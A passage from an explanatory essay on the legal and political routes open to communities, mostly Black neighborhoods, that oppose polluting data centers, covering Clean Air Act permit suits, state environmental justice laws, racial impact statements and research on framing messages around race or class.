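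The 2025 revocation of Executive Order 12898 mattered less in court because the order had never given anyone a right to sue. Lawyers could cite a poor environmental justice analysis only when challenging a federal decision on other grounds. According to ABC News, the administration has also told agencies to exempt data center projects from environmental review and to limit public comment. Residents may now lose the environmental justice analysis as well as the chance to question it.

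They have also lost an official source of evidence. In February 2025 the EPA took down EJScreen, its online map of pollution and demographics. Hampton and Nost had to use an archived copy of a related EPA tool, and Carbon Direct used EJScreen data it had saved in 2024. These saved copies become less accurate as neighborhoods change.

Some states still offer more protection:

| Legal route | What residents must show | Main limit |
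|---|---|---|
| Title VI lawsuit in federal court | Intentional discrimination | Evidence of motive is rare |
| Title VI complaint to a federal agency | Discriminatory effect, where the agency's rules still cover it | The agency decides whether to act |
| Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 | Discriminatory effect of a state or local government's methods | Applies to governments, not directly to developers |
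| New Jersey's environmental justice law of 2020 | That a new facility would add to a disproportionate burden | Covers only certain kinds of facility |
| Clean Air Act lawsuit | A missing permit or a broken emissions limit | A company can end the violation without ending the inequality |

New Jersey's law is unusual because it generally requires the state to refuse a permit if a new facility would worsen a disproportionate burden in an "overburdened community", which the law defines by residents' income, race or limited English. The law covers major sources of air pollution, so it could apply to a data center with large gas turbines but probably not to one that runs on grid power. New York also requires regulators to consider existing burdens before they grant certain permits. Mississippi and Tennessee seem to have no comparable law.

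Cities can also restrict data centers. Everett, Massachusetts, has limited their size in a redevelopment district, and supporters say the rules protect an overburdened community. But the rules don't limit the number of data centers, according to Advocate News, so several smaller ones could together strain the area as much as a large one.

### The turbine cases rest on permits

The NAACP's case over the turbines in Memphis and Southaven rests on the Clean Air Act, not civil rights law. The act lets private groups sue polluters after giving 60 days' notice. The NAACP's June 2025 notice was enough to bring changes in Memphis, where Shelby County issued a permit for some of the turbines the next month.

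In the Southaven case, now in federal court, the NAACP argues that the turbines are a major source of pollution and needed a federal permit before they ran. Mississippi exempted them as mobile equipment, so the central question is whether a turbine on a trailer counts as a stationary power plant. The NAACP's claim doesn't depend on the race of the people nearby.

Residents of Covington, Georgia, similarly say that some of the nearly three dozen generators for a temporary data center were running before the state issued permits (Blackmore, *AI's Data Center Boom Keeps Finding Black Communities*, 2026). LaTricea Adams, who leads the Memphis group Young, Gifted & Green, said of data centers, "There's not even case law yet" (Axios, *AI boom fuels "environmental justice" fears in communities of color*, 2025). That is true of civil rights law, but lawyers can draw on decades of cases on air permits.

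A permit case can greatly help a Black neighborhood, but it can't establish that the siting was unjust. If the court required catalytic controls on every turbine in Southaven, most of the local benefit would go to the people in the hotspot, three-quarters of whom are Black. But with a valid permit, the company could keep running the turbines in the same place, and the neighbors would still breathe more of the exhaust than anyone else.

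The same is true of cases about procedure. A Virginia judge overturned the rezoning for a huge data center development in Prince William County because the county had not made documents public, according to the AI Now Institute. A county that loses this way can usually publish the documents and vote again. The delay may end a project, although a richer developer can wait for the new vote.

### Racial impact statements

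The redlining researchers want governments to prepare a racial impact statement before they approve a data center. Iowa has required something similar for criminal sentencing bills since 2008. For a data center, the statement could estimate who would be exposed to the pollution and noise, compare them with a wider population, and describe how other sites or controls would change the results.

A useful statement would show results for several distances, include the power plants as well as the data center, and list the alternatives the developer had rejected. A statement that covered only Mississippi would have left out most of the people in the Southaven hotspot, because they live in Tennessee. Comparing the neighbors with the whole country would show a racial disparity at almost any urban site.

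A statement would also have to come early enough to affect the decision. Tucson, Arizona, requires all documents about a data center project to be public 90 days before any public meeting, according to the AI Now Institute. Officials in Augusta authorized the project without a hearing, so the public would have seen a statement only if the law had required officials to publish it.

Officials could read in the statement that a data center would mostly harm Black residents and still approve it. That approval wouldn't be enough to prove discrimination in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) that knowing a policy will harm a group is different from adopting it for that reason. The statement's main effect would be political, because officials would have to defend their choice in public and residents would have figures to use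 against them.

A government that refused a site only because of its neighbors' race could face a constitutional challenge. It would be safer to use the statement to identify a problem and then apply a rule that doesn't mention race, such as stricter pollution limits where the air is already dirty.

### Whether stressing inequality wins support

A true claim about inequality may not win over the voters needed to change the rules. Micah English and Joshua Kalla tested this in *Racial Equality Frames and Public Policy Support* (2021). They gave different groups of Americans descriptions of progressive policies, such as a higher minimum wage and student debt relief, that were either neutral or framed in terms of racial justice, class, or both. The class framing was generally the most effective at increasing support across racial and political groups, while the racial framing did not increase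 it.

In a 2022 study of COVID-19, Allison Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues found that White Americans who read about the inequalities behind the pandemic's racial disparities became less afraid of the disease, less empathetic toward people vulnerable to it, and less supportive of safety precautions. One explanation is that readers who learn that a danger falls mainly on other people worry less about themselves.

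The same could happen with data centers. A white voter who hears that the pollution goes to Black neighborhoods may conclude that it won't reach the suburbs. But the effect would probably be smaller, because every household gets an electricity bill, which makes data centers harder to dismiss as somebody else's problem. Opposition is also already high. In a Heatmap poll that Merchant cites, 55 percent of Americans strongly opposed a data center in their area, which leaves fewer people for any message to win over.

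No published experiment seems to have tested how messages about race or class affect opinions of data centers. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed people about the reasons for their views, and opponents in both parties most often mentioned water, resources and the environment. Their answers show which reasons come to mind, but not which message would change a person's opinion. A proper test would randomly assign people to read about bills, racial disparities, class or none of these, then ask about both bans and pollution controls. Both questions are needed because a message could increase opposition to data centers nearby without increasing support for protecting anyone else.

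Many organizers already emphasize class. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, contrasts working people with corporations and says the buildout "is not inevitable". In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) reports that an organizer in El Paso said rural Texans had noticed that politicians with no money for schools were giving billions to data centers. The evidence on bills and tax breaks supports this message better than the evidence on location does, since data centers have not generally gone to poor places. The racial message has more support from the evidence on existing sites, even if it persuades fewer people.

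A class message can also hold together an unusual coalition. More than 800 groups in 49 states oppose planned data centers, according to Spotlight PA (2026), which suggests that the issue may not have become partisan yet. Convergence, a magazine for organizers, describes an alliance between Black neighborhoods in Memphis and mostly white communities in Southaven. Both want cleaner turbines, but they could still disagree about where else the turbines should go, and a campaign that never mentions race would do little to address that disagreement.

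Advocates can reply that describing a harm accurately matters for reasons besides persuasion. Residents who have lived beside polluters for generations may want officials to acknowledge what happened, and scholars of environmental justice count that recognition as part of justice. Officials and residents also need a record of who bears the burden to tell whether a new rule has reduced it for everyone or only for people with good lawyers. Mahoney writes that Black environmental activists have long wanted "a meaningful say" in whether polluting facilities get built in their communities, as well as protection from the pollution. Paudel argues that communities with real decision-making power can prevent some of the harm.

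This is a good reason to collect the evidence and present it to regulators, courts and residents, but a weaker reason to lead with race in every campaign. If white voters respond as they did in the COVID-19 study, the people whose harm the campaign set out to describe will lose protection. An organizer could talk to voters across the state about electricity bills and still present the figures on race at the permit hearing.
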